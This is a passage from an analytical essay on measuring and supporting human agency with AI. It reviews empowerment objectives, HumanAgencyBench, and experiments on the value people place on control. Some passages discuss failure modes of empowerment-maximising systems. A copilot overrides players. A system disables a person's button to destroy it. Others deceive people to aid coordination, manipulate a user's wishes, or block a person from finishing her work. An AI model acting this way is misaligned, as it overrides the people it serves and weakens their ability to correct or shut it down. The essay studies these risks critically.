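Suppose she has *k* buttons, each of which is certain to produce its own result. If she is equally likely to press any of them, the result is uncertain by log₂ *k* bits before she presses and certain afterwards, so her empowerment is log₂ *k* bits. Four buttons give 2 bits. Two buttons with the same effect count as one. If she has two buttons and each produces the other's result one time in ten, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the result is random and doesn't depend on which one she presses, her empowerment is zero.

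### Helping without knowing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) made empowerment an objective for assistants. Most assistants try to infer a person's goal and then help her reach it, which goes wrong if they infer the wrong goal. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to any other reward the assistant has. In their example, a robot controls four doors and wrongly infers that a person wants to go through door B when she wants door C. A robot that maximised her empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not add to her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

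In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid tries to reach a goal square, and an assistant that can't see the goal moves heavy blocks out of her way. With the person walled in at the centre by four blocks, 100 trials gave these results:

| Assistant | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
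| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The assistants that tried to infer the person's goal failed when they pushed a block onto it. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no more information about the goal, so both stayed stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment avoided this problem but took nearly twice as long as one that inferred the goal from a good short list of possible goals. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is better when it can be accurate.

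They then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot, which couldn't see the flags, could change the player's commands. Computing empowerment takes too long during a game, so Du and colleagues made a rough estimate by simulating ten random flights from each position and measuring how widely the end points varied. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with a copilot trained using this estimate and 17 per cent with one trained without it.

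The evidence that players felt more in control is weaker. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked. Players' comments suggest that the empowerment copilot steadied the lander but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. So it helped people succeed partly by doing some of the flying, although its objective was meant to increase their influence.

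When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. The same problem can arise outside video games, because reaching a goal usually closes off alternatives. Landing the craft rules out the other places it could have come down, and finishing a family history rules out the other books the draft could have become. An assistant that is rewarded too heavily for keeping options open therefore has an incentive to keep its user from finishing.

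### Influence that a person actually uses

Random flights become a poor way to estimate empowerment as the surroundings grow more complicated. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) offers a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations. It uses the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later, called effective empowerment, in place of the largest possible mutual information. The assistant learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's latest action, and its reward is how much knowing the action improves the prediction.

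On the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested the new method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained to imitate human play in place of the person. In a cramped kitchen the new method scored 91, against 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred the person's rewards and 5 for the older empowerment method. The random assistant is the most useful comparison, because it scored higher than both of the other methods. In a ring-shaped kitchen the new method scored 8.4 and each of the others about 6.

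In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant seemed to defer to the simulated person. A pot at the top was nearly full, and filling it would have got a dish ready sooner, but the assistant waited until she had put an onion in an empty pot and then added one there itself. Following her lead gave her choice of pot more influence over the outcome.

The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward, which measures how far she gets what she wants, has a lower bound that rises with her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so the average includes goals that hardly anyone has, and the bound guarantees little to a person with one particular goal. The paper illustrates the danger with a couple who decide to have a child. Parenthood leaves them with far fewer places to go on holiday, so an assistant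 that maximised their options might try to talk them out of it. None of these experiments involved real people.

### Power as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that mutual information says nothing about whether people can get what they might want. They build a measure out of goals instead. A goal is a set of world states in which the person would count it as attained. Her capability to attain goal *g* from state *s*, written *C*, is 1 if *s* is already in that set. Otherwise it is the average capability in the next state, reduced by a discount factor γ:

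*C*(*g*, *s*) = γ × average of *C*(*g*, *s*′).

If no route leads to the goal, *C* is 0. Capability is therefore the probability that she gets there, marked down for delay. It takes account of how she would really behave if she had that goal, mistakes included. Her power is

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*, *s*)^ζ,

summed over all the goals she might have. The exponent ζ (unrelated to the penalty factor above) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. They derive the form of the equation from a list of conditions. One is that a person with a choice between two certain results has more power than a person with a choice between two coin tosses, which is why ζ must exceed 1.

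With an exponent of 2 and no delay, the sums are easy:

| Goals within reach | Sum of squared capabilities | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Four, each certain if she tries for it | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
| Four, each with an even chance | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |
| One, certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Four, each with a one-in-four chance whatever she does | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 bits |

Four equally likely results are worth no more than one certain result. The last row shows Heitzig and Potham's main reason for choosing 2. A person who can do nothing while chance picks among four results is in the opposite position to someone who can pick among them herself, so Heitzig and Potham want the first person's score to be as far below zero as the second person's is above it.

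The remaining steps combine people and times. Total power at one moment is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

summed over people, where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total of −log₂(½ + ½) = 0, while one with 2 bits and one with none have −log₂(¼ + 1), or about −0.32, so the equal division scores higher. With ξ = 2, taking a person's only bit of power can't be justified by any gain to three others who have one bit each. To get long-term power, Heitzig and Potham add up a transformed version of *P* over future moments, with later ones counting for less, and average over the ways things might go. They choose the transformations so that a period of very low power, or a serious risk of one, weighs heavily.

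The AI system then favours actions that raise long-term human power, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure may have left out something important. It never tries to learn what people want. Heitzig and Potham derive some attractive behaviour from this design. For example, the system would eventually obey an order it can't undo, perhaps after asking for confirmation, because if it never let people finish anything, their capability to finish would be zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a person who errs one time in ten, it asks once. It would also offer a menu of limited length, since people choose badly from very long ones.

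A less welcome consequence is that the goal of protecting human agency can give a system a reason to overrule a human decision. In one of their examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system lets her pause it if she is unlikely to do so often, but disables the button that would destroy it unless the chance of her pressing the button is negligible, because destroying the system would permanently reduce her power.

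All of this work is theoretical. Heitzig and Potham prove results about simplified situations and leave experiments to later work. The calculations also assume that the system already has a sound model of the world and of how people behave, and building that model would be most of the difficulty in practice.

### Four buttons and a robot

Measures of this kind do well on the dinghy case, where a history of events failed. If the autopilot would stay off, the woman can reach either of two results, arrival or shipwreck. If it would step in, she can only arrive. Empowerment therefore counts a decision right even if she never uses it. A drawback is that it also counts the power to wreck her own boat. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to belong to some goal, so their measure treats shipwreck as something she might want.

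The measures are much worse at capturing who does the work. Suppose a woman has four buttons, each of which commands a robot to write a different version of the family history. She has 2 bits of power. Another woman who can write any of the four versions herself, with certain success, also has 2 bits, because both can bring about the same four final states and nothing else enters the calculation. If the second woman would succeed only 80 per cent of the time, her power would be log₂(4 × 0.64), or about 1.36 bits, and the slowness of writing would lower it further. A system that maximised power in this sense would have good reason to give her the buttons. Heitzig and Potham analyse a similar robot, which labels each of several buttons with one of its own plans so that the set covers the person's possible goals as well as it can.

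She could still ignore the buttons and write. But if she came to rely on them and lost the ability to write, the measure would not show a loss.

If the state also records who wrote each version, as the defender of fuller descriptions would have it, there are eight possible goals, because each version can be by her or by the robot. With the buttons alone she still has 2 bits. If she can also write each version with an 80 per cent chance of success, she has log₂(4 + 2.56), or about 2.71 bits. The system then has a reason to keep her able to write, but no reason to make her write. For many people that would be about right, since the woman who would rather restore a boat is free to do so.

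But someone has to decide that the record should include authorship and not typefaces. If the robot offers each of the four versions in 20 typefaces, and each combination counts as a goal, the buttons alone give log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure is distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. They also consider counting each possible continuation of events as a goal, which would include how a result comes about as well as the result. But this would also include countless trivial differences, and it would give a woman's wish to write about her grandmother no more weight than a wish to sit in a different chair while writing.

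### A test for chatbots

No current chatbot computes anyone's empowerment, but researchers can check whether chatbots behave in ways that seem to support agency. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment. They tested 25 language models on 3,000 invented messages from users, covering six kinds of behaviour:

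| Behaviour | The user's message | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something essential | Asks for it |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | Helps the user act on the odd value |
| Correct misinformation | Contains one false statement among many facts | Points it out unprompted |
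| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaves the decision with the user |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | Guides and holds the answer back |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become a partner or adviser | Declines and explains its limits |

Language models wrote the messages, checked them and scored the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. In one test of learning, a student asked why a statistic kept falling as she added variables to her analysis, and asked not to be told directly. A reply that asked her what the statistic measures and suggested an experiment with random variables kept all 10 points. A reply that explained the reason fell to zero, losing 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for leaving her nothing to work out and more for other faults.

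Support for agency was generally low to moderate and varied considerably between developers. Anthropic's models supported it most overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation. An average score is therefore hard to interpret, because a model can let people make their own decisions and still push its values on them. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage treating it as a score to maximise.

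They also suggest that supporting agency is in tension with training models to follow instructions, and that neither this training nor greater capability reliably produces the behaviours they want. The tension is clearest in the test of important decisions. Early versions were too easy because the models always handed the decision back, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. A model now loses points if it follows the user's instruction to decide. In the test of learning, however, the user has asked for guidance without the answer, so following the instruction also supports her agency. Training models to follow instructions can therefore help or hurt agency, depending on what people ask for.

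The test of important decisions also rests on a contestable idea of agency. Someone who asks a system to choose between two jobs may have thought hard about it and decided that she would rather not choose. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that current models shouldn't make such decisions after one brief exchange. That is a sensible precaution, but it needs more argument as an account of agency.

None of the six tests measures whether a model leaves people a part in work they would like to do. A chatbot that asked the woman which relatives the family history was for, corrected the date of a wedding and then wrote the whole book would do well on the first and third. Only the tests of learning and of important decisions reward a model for leaving something undone, and in the learning test the user has already asked the model to do so.

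### Empowering someone whose goals can be shaped

The fourth view is urgent if AI systems can shape what people want, but in that case it is also unclear what empowering a person means. A system might arrange for a woman to want something easy and then make her very good at getting it. Her success would partly reflect the system's power over her.

Heitzig and Potham answer the crudest form of this problem. Because they count every goal a person might have, a system can't raise her score by persuading her to want less. With four buttons, she has 2 bits of power whether she wants the fourth result or has never considered it. But persuading her doesn't lower the score either. If the system persuaded her to always press the first button, her measured power would still be 2 bits.

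Effective empowerment does respond to such persuasion, because it depends on what she actually does. If she is equally likely to press any of the four buttons, she scores 2 bits. If she presses the first 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, she scores about 0.24, so a system maximising the measure has an incentive not to steer her towards one button. But it has the same incentive to unsettle a choice she made for herself. A woman who has decided to write about her grandmother, and does so every evening, is as predictable as one the system has manipulated, and she would score higher if she kept changing her mind.

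A limit on how far a system may change people's values, like the one in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, avoids both problems but creates a third. Good advice and good history books also change what people value, and Mitelut and colleagues call openness to persuasion a feature of human evolution and not a failure. A limit strict enough to stop manipulation might also stop a system from mentioning that her great-grandfather's letters are worth reading.

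One could try to measure an AI system's influence by comparing what a person wants with what she would have wanted without it. This comparison is reasonable for a single new system, but it becomes less useful as AI systems take part in people's schooling, work and friendships, because there is then no recent version of the person that they haven't influenced. The baseline isn't neutral either, because relatives, employers and advertisers would still have influenced her wishes.

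Another test is whether she would accept the influence if she understood how it worked. This sorts many cases correctly. She would probably not mind learning that the system had suggested the letters because they might interest her, but she would mind learning that it had praised her dull chapters so that she would tire of the project sooner. A system that can shape her wishes may also be able to shape her standards for accepting influence, so a very capable manipulator could still pass the test. The test works best when other people can inspect what the system did and she can discuss it with someone who doesn't depend on the same system.

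Honesty should be protected separately, because deceiving people can increase their measured power. Heitzig and Potham note that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. For example, two cousins might each agree to transcribe half the letters only after the system falsely told them that the other had already begun. Both could then attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about each other and what the system's own model predicts, which means that protecting human agency would take two objectives.

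The manipulability objection therefore shows that empowerment can't be defined from the structure of the world alone, though the concept still has meaning. Someone has to judge which influences are acceptable and which options matter, just as Broome's rule requires a judgement about which outcomes are worth distinguishing. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems increasingly to make these assessments, because people can't foresee the effects of a very capable system's actions. They also allow that systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer. They may be right about safety, but this would be an odd way to protect people's control over their own lives, because a woman who wanted to choose her own projects would lose that choice to the system.

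## Whether people give up money for control that gains them nothing

Keeping a decision rather than delegating it usually changes what a person earns. A manager who won't hand over a project may like being in charge, but she may also distrust her deputy, overrate her own judgement or fear a risk the deputy would take. To test whether people value control itself, an experimenter has to rule out these other reasons and see whether people still give something up to keep the decision.

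Offering people the chance to delegate and counting how many refuse doesn't show whether they value control for its own sake. A refusal also depends on what they expect the other person to do, how they feel about risk and uncertainty, and whether they care what the other person earns, and the experimenter sees none of these. Questionnaires don't settle it either, because people who say that making their own decisions matters to them are probably thinking of decisions where doing so benefits them. Researchers also can't safely adjust for everything measurable and call the remainder a taste for control, because the remainder includes every measurement error. This objection applies to the comparisons of self-employed people with employees.

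### A minimum requirement and two lotteries

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) avoided the problem by using two tasks that seemed unrelated to each other. The participants were mostly students in Zurich. In the first task, a principal holds the right to choose one of two projects and how much effort to put in. Effort is just a number that sets the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Higher numbers cost more points, and whoever holds the right pays. An agent may take over the decision. In most rounds, the principal earns more from one project and the agent earns more from the other.

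The researchers asked the principal for the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide, rather than whether she wanted to delegate. The agent had already chosen his effort in private. If it reached her minimum, he made the decision; otherwise, she did. Her answer couldn't influence his effort, so she had no reason to bluff. Overstating her minimum could leave her with a decision she would rather have handed over, and understating it could give away one she would rather have kept. She also didn't need to guess what he would do, so her beliefs about him didn't affect her answer.

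In one of the ten rounds, success paid the principal 220 points from her favourite project and 190 from the agent's. Failure paid 100, and an effort of *E* cost 0.01 × *E*² points. A principal who cares only about her average earnings does best with an effort of 60, which costs 36 points and leaves her an average of 136. If she delegates to an agent whose effort is *e*, she pays nothing for effort and averages 100 + 0.9*e*, which is also 136 when *e* is 40, so she should set her minimum at 40. Suppose she sets it at 65 instead.

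| | She keeps the decision | She delegates at her minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 65% |
| Her points after success | 220 − 36 = 184 | 190 |
| Her points after failure | 100 − 36 = 64 | 100 |
| Her average | 136 | 158.5 |

By choosing 65, she indicates that she values the two columns equally, even though delegating would earn her 22.5 points more on average. If she judges earnings only by their average, keeping the decision must itself be worth 22.5 points to her.

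Real people also care about risk, and the second task accounts for that. Each principal saw 20 lotteries, two from each of her ten rounds, and stated the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. Bartling and colleagues shuffled the lotteries, did not mention projects or agents, and did not tell her that her own choices had produced them. A computer then drew a payment at random. She received it if it was at least as high as the amount she had stated and otherwise played the lottery, so it was again best for her to answer truthfully. Each lottery also showed what another participant would get, so generosity could affect both tasks alike.

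If *C* is her price for the lottery she would face by keeping the decision, and *D* is her price for the one she would face by delegating, then at her minimum

*C* + intrinsic value of the decision right = *D*.

The intrinsic value is therefore *D* − *C*. A cautious principal who places no value on control might set her minimum at 35 instead of 40 because she dislikes the chance of ending up with only 64 points. In the second task, the same caution lowers the value she puts on each lottery to a little under 129, so the difference between them is about zero, as it should be.

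The difference combines what people gain from deciding with what they lose when someone else decides for them. Bartling and colleagues point out that they can't separate the two.

### Size, stakes and conflict of interest

On average, the 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent higher than the control lotteries. Averaged over their own choices, 83 per cent of the principals priced the delegation lotteries higher and 16 per cent priced them lower. The average difference was positive in all ten rounds. Principals who valued control more than others in one round tended to do so in the other rounds, though the correlation was only moderate.

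The figure of 16.7 per cent may be too high, because averaging percentages can make careless pricing look like a taste for control. Suppose a principal thinks two lotteries equally good but carelessly prices one at 80 and the other at 120. The difference is +50 per cent if the delegation lottery gets the higher price and −33 per cent if it gets the lower one. If she makes each mistake equally often, the average is about +8 per cent, even though she has no preference for control. Bartling and colleagues also compared the lotteries' average payoffs, which involve no pricing, and found that the delegation lotteries were worth 7.1 per cent more, a difference far too large to be chance. This figure is probably too low for cautious people, who would accept a lower average payoff from the delegation lottery because it is safer.

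Bartling and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- **Loss aversion:** principals start with the decision right and may hate losing it. But those who were more averse to losses in a separate set of gambles did not value control more.
- **Illusion of control:** 91 per cent would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their payoffs instead of letting the experimenter roll them.
- **Revenge:** a principal keeps the decision only if the agent's effort falls short, so she might choose a low effort to punish him, which would make her control lottery look poor. This should matter most when he has missed a very low minimum, but the measured value of control was larger when the minimum was high.

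The term "minimum requirement" may also sound like a demand, and people may demand a lot out of habit, as they do when haggling. The researchers tried to prevent this by explaining the trade-off, testing participants on it, and showing each principal her two lotteries side by side before she confirmed her choices. But the task is complicated, so some of the premium may still come from this habit.

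Five of the rounds repeated the other five with every payoff doubled. Doubling the payoffs roughly doubled the value people placed on control, so they were not paying a small fixed fee to have something to do.

More surprisingly, Bartling and colleagues found that the intrinsic value of control was smallest where the two sides' favourite projects differed most, whereas on the insurance account control is more valuable the further the two sides' aims diverge. In two rounds both projects paid both people the same, so it didn't matter who chose, and principals still priced the delegation lotteries significantly higher. (In one of these rounds the difference in average payoffs was not significant.) Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision when it also serves the other person. Their finding doesn't contradict the insurance account of why people usually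 want control more during a conflict, because their measure excludes that motive.

### A replication, and decisions made in pairs

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions and software, and reported it in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Their 60 individual principals valued control at 17.0 per cent, almost exactly the original figure. The first result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke, but the replication used the same tasks and formula, so it shares any faults in them, including the effect of careless pricing.

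Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of people act as principals. The two members of each pair could chat on screen and had to agree on every decision. The researchers expected pairs to value control less than individuals do, because earlier research had found that teams pay more attention to money. The pairs' average was 17.6 per cent, no different from that of individuals.

The average combines two groups of pairs that valued control very differently. After the experiment, each member said whether they had felt excluded from the decisions or had given up at some point. In 21 pairs neither member reported either, and these "smooth" pairs valued control at 8.6 per cent. In the other nine pairs at least one member did, and these pairs valued control at 38.7 per cent. The reports were consistent with how the pairs had behaved. Members of smooth pairs agreed on their first proposal for the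 minimum effort 89 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in the other pairs.

Talking a decision over may remove some of the taste for control in the smooth pairs, but each member of a pair also holds only half a decision right, so she has less to enjoy in the first place. The figure for the pairs in conflict is hard to trust. People who have stopped talking to each other probably also price lotteries carelessly, which by itself raises the percentage. Nobody assigned pairs to conflict at random, either, so people who care a lot about control may have caused the quarrels. With nine pairs in one of the groups, this part of the analysis can't be much more than exploratory, which is what Buffat and colleagues call it in the abstract of the published version.

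### Betting on one's own answer

Owens and colleagues studied a different kind of control, in which people could bet on themselves or on someone else. Students at the University of Delaware took a quiz of ten logic questions. Each was matched with a partner who took a different quiz. Beforehand, they saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer it correctly. Then they chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a particular question correctly.

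Both bets pay $20, so someone who wants money should take the one more likely to pay off, whatever her attitude to risk. If she thinks she has a 45 per cent chance of success and her partner has a 50 per cent chance, betting on herself costs her an expected $1 (5 per cent of $20).

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of choices. If they had cared only about money, they would have done so in 56.4 per cent, given their stated beliefs. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets, depending on how one estimates the price at which each person would switch. Owens and colleagues call this the control premium.

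The gap was smaller in an earlier version of the study by Owens and colleagues, from 2012. When 86 people chose with their own estimates on the screen, they bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of choices, against a predicted 56.3 per cent. Another 22 people, who gave no estimates and saw the questions while choosing, bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. Owens and colleagues think that people hesitate to take the worse bet when they can see from two numbers that it is worse. But the second group could also have become more optimistic while looking at the questions, so their choices are weaker evidence of a taste for control.

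The people who saw their estimates were less willing to bet on themselves when doing so was likely to cost them more money. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves in 65.8 per cent of choices, 12 percentage points more than predicted. When the chances were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the likelier bet.

Overconfidence explains a good deal. If everyone had judged correctly, half of all choices should have favoured the participant's own answer, and the 2012 version attributes about two thirds of the excess over half to inflated beliefs. But some of that apparent overconfidence could be a preference for control. To reward honest estimates, Owens and colleagues sometimes paid people according to their own answer and sometimes gave them a lottery with known odds, and a higher estimate made the first more likely. Someone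 who would rather depend on herself than on chance therefore had a reason to overstate her chances.

People may also prefer to bet on themselves because they know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and many dislike betting on odds they can't judge. Owens and colleagues gave one group the partner's own estimates, his score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had solved each question. In that group the overall gap fell to 0.4 points, which supports this explanation. However, a few people who repeatedly bet on the partner against their own estimates caused much of the fall. Among people who followed a consistent rule, the average premium was higher than in the groups with less information. The best-informed group had only 26 people, too few to settle the question.

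The experiment comes closer to participation than the Zurich one because people earned their money by solving problems instead of typing an effort level. But they took the whole quiz whichever bets they chose, so they paid only to make their earnings depend on their own answers. The woman in the dinghy wanted something similar when she preferred an autopilot that would stay off.

### Choosing between equally good options

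Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, use a simpler method. They find two options that a person likes equally, then ask what she would pay to choose between them herself. If the options are equally good to her, she can't lose by letting somebody else choose, so neither distrust nor overconfidence gives her a reason to pay.

Each participant chose ten times between two lotteries, one fixed and one whose top prize changed each time. If she took the fixed lottery when the other's top prize was low and switched when it was high, some prize in between would make her like the two equally. A computer program selected each new prize to make her answer as informative as possible, and it also estimated how consistently she chose. The researchers then offered her the fixed lottery and the version of the other that she should like just as much. She could choose between them or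 let another person choose for her, and the price of choosing varied. Some prices were negative, so she would give up money by letting the other person choose.

Of 1,422 online participants, 53.8 per cent would pay to make the choice themselves, 27.1 per cent would pay to have someone else make it, and 19.1 per cent would pay for neither. On average, the first group would pay 14 per cent of the lottery's expected value and the second group 9 per cent. Counting payments to avoid choosing as negative, the average across all participants was 5.0 per cent.

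The two lotteries may not have been equally good to every participant, and anyone who slightly preferred one would benefit from choosing. For the 49 per cent who had answered most consistently, Freundt and colleagues calculated that this benefit was less than 1 per cent of the lotteries' value, yet this group would still pay 5.6 per cent to choose. A repeat with university students in a laboratory gave similar results.

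When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average payment fell by half, although 46.7 per cent would still pay something. So much of what people pay for seems to be keeping another person out of the decision. The rest is for choosing itself, or for not leaving things to chance. Paying to avoid a coin toss is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which most people preferred a random pick from four identical-looking chocolates. But the lotteries differed visibly, and people may care more about choosing when the options differ.

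Freundt and colleagues also gave participants standard questionnaires on how much control they feel they have over their lives and how much they want. The answers were unrelated to how much participants would pay for a choice that gained them nothing.

### Self-reliance, power, interference and authorship

People may pay to keep a decision for different reasons. In the Zurich experiment, whoever held the decision right also affected the agent's earnings, so a principal might have enjoyed having power over the agent. She might have wanted to keep others from interfering with her own earnings, or to depend on herself.

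Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate these motives by running several versions of such an experiment in France and Japan. People in both countries placed a significant intrinsic value on control. Of the three motives tested (independence from others, power and self-reliance), only self-reliance made a significant difference, and it did so in both countries. This suggests that people don't value control mainly because it gives them power over others. The similarity between the countries also counts against the idea that only people from individualistic Western cultures value control for its own sake, although evidence from two rich countries can't settle that.

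Interference plays a larger role in other experiments. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others should not affect their payoffs. The premium also halved when a coin replaced a person, which suggests that interference matters. Ferreira and colleagues found no significant effect of interference, but they may have missed a modest one. The tasks also differ, because whoever decides in the Zurich design also sets the chance of success, which leaves more room for self-reliance to matter than a choice between two lotteries does.

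*Don't patronize me!* proposes that a preference for authorship may explain why people keep control in such experiments. This preference comes closest to what the woman with the family history wants. It is also the hardest to isolate, because a person who decides for herself usually becomes the author of the result, relies on herself and keeps others out of the decision at the same time.

The differences matter for an AI system that offers to help her. If she mainly dislikes interference, the system can satisfy her by waiting until she asks. If she wants to rely on herself, even help she has asked for may spoil the result for her. If she wants power over other people, letting her write her own book won't give her that power.

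### How much of the sceptic's account survives

The sceptic predicted that people would pay nothing for control if they had accurate beliefs and the delegate shared their interests. The experiments come close to these conditions in different ways, and on average people still pay. So insurance and mistakes, even together, can't fully explain why people pay for control. Freundt and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because their method needs the fewest assumptions and their sample is by far the largest.

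But the sceptic is right about many individuals. The share of people for whom this is true depends heavily on the method, and in the study by Owens and colleagues, even on how one interprets the same choices.

| | Pay to keep control | Pay nothing | Pay to give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | 83% | about 1% | 16% |
| Owens and colleagues, 2012, generous estimate | 66% | 15% | 19% |
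| Owens and colleagues, 2012, strict estimate | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Freundt and colleagues, another person chooses | 54% | 19% | 27% |

The rows for Owens and colleagues cover the people who followed a consistent rule. The strict estimate counts a person as paying for control only if she knowingly took a worse bet at least once. Some people who never did so may still have been willing to pay a little for control, but too little to show in their ten choices, so the true share probably lies between the two estimates. On either estimate, a system that assumed everyone wants control would be wrong about at least a third of these people, some of whom would pay to avoid having it.

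A sceptic could also argue that people keep control out of habit. Keeping one's options open is usually useful outside the laboratory, and people may do it even where it gains them nothing. None of these experiments rules this out, because they are short, and participants in Zurich learned nothing about their results until the end, so they had little chance to unlearn a mistaken habit. An experimenter could test the explanation by letting people delegate hundreds of times to the same reliable delegate and seeing whether they stop giving up money for control. The related claim that people lose their attachment to control as they get used to a substitute would need the same test.

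These results also don't weaken the claim that people want only to *feel* in control. Participants who paid for control got both actual control and the feeling of it, and could not buy the feeling alone for less.

Buffat and colleagues treat the taste for control as a source of bad decisions, because a firm cares about results and not about whether someone enjoyed making the choice. That makes sense for a manager who spends the shareholders' money. Owens and colleagues observe that a person who loses money through a false belief is plainly worse off, but that this is much less clear for a person who spends it on control. An assistant that works for her, and not for her employer, should correct losses caused by false beliefs but has no obvious reason to stop her from spending money on control.

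### From lotteries to a life's projects

The sums in these experiments were small. In the worked example, the 22.5 points were worth 1.35 Swiss francs, and the average premium in the 2012 version of the quiz study was between $0.62 and $1.19. The value of control doubled when Bartling and colleagues doubled the stakes, but the stakes were still too small to show what people would do when the decision concerns a career or an operation. People might pay the same percentage for control, or they might pay more to keep decisions that shape their lives. They might also be more willing to hand over a decision when a mistake would be terrible.

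Even if the percentages did carry over, they would be too small to change the result for the family history. Its author needed to value writing the book herself at more than 5 points, when the best book was worth 10. A premium of 5 to 17 per cent of the result would be 0.5 to 1.7 points, so she should still let the system write everything. These experiments fall far short of proving that people would rather do their own work than have a machine do it better.

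The experiments don't show that her 6 points are unrealistic, either. They were about the right to decide, as the Swiss study of political rights was, or about whose answer determined the payment, and they included hardly any of what she cares about. A principal typing "60" isn't making the kind of effort a person makes to read her great-grandfather's handwriting, and people don't remember a lottery as the way they spent a winter. Researchers chose such tasks because they have no meaning outside the laboratory, which removes every ordinary reason for wanting control. If doing something oneself is valuable because of what the thing is, choosing such tasks also removes much of the value the researchers would need to measure.

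## Whether people want to keep a part in tasks that AI could do

Researchers have begun to ask which everyday activities people would hand over to AI. Choices about a journal, a holiday or a job resemble the woman's choice about her family history more than laboratory lotteries do. But they are also harder to interpret, because people may keep a task out of distrust, fear for their jobs or reluctance to share their data.

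### Nine areas of life

In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 289 American adults each considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). They were most willing to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate tasks concerning mental health and emotional support (1.51). Averages for the other six areas ranged from 1.93 for creative work to 2.26 for learning.

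Of the 2,601 answers, 15.0 per cent chose full delegation and 16.0 per cent chose no delegation. These are shares of answers, not people, so one person may want an AI system to book all her flights and write none of her journal. The averages also hide disagreement. In personal finance, 18.7 per cent of answers were "none" and 17.0 per cent were "the entire amount".

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how delegation varied with people's other answers, adjusting for the area of life, the person's background and several other attitudes. Each additional point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.077 points less delegation, and each additional point of trust in the AI with 0.473 points more. Both questions used five-point scales, so the most worried people wanted about 0.3 points less delegation than the least worried, while the most trusting wanted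 about 1.9 points more than the least trusting. This fits the sceptic's view that people mostly keep control as insurance.

But these are correlations, because the survey didn't change anyone's trust or worries. Someone who loves planning trips may look for reasons to keep doing it and so rate the AI as less trustworthy. The trust question also came after the delegation question, and some people may have answered it to seem consistent. The statistical model adjusts for how far people want the AI to lead when it works with a human. That is close to the delegation question itself, so adjusting for it could hide part of the effect of worry or trust. The worry question also doesn't measure the whole preference for agency, since the woman might expect an exciting winter without her book and still want to have written it.

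The sample was also favourable to AI. Everyone in it had used AI, 61.9 per cent had a positive attitude towards it, and 54 per cent used language models at least daily. By contrast, a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite found half of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. People who most want to do things themselves are probably less likely to use AI, so a sample made up entirely of AI users may understate how often people would delegate nothing and how much fulfilment matters.

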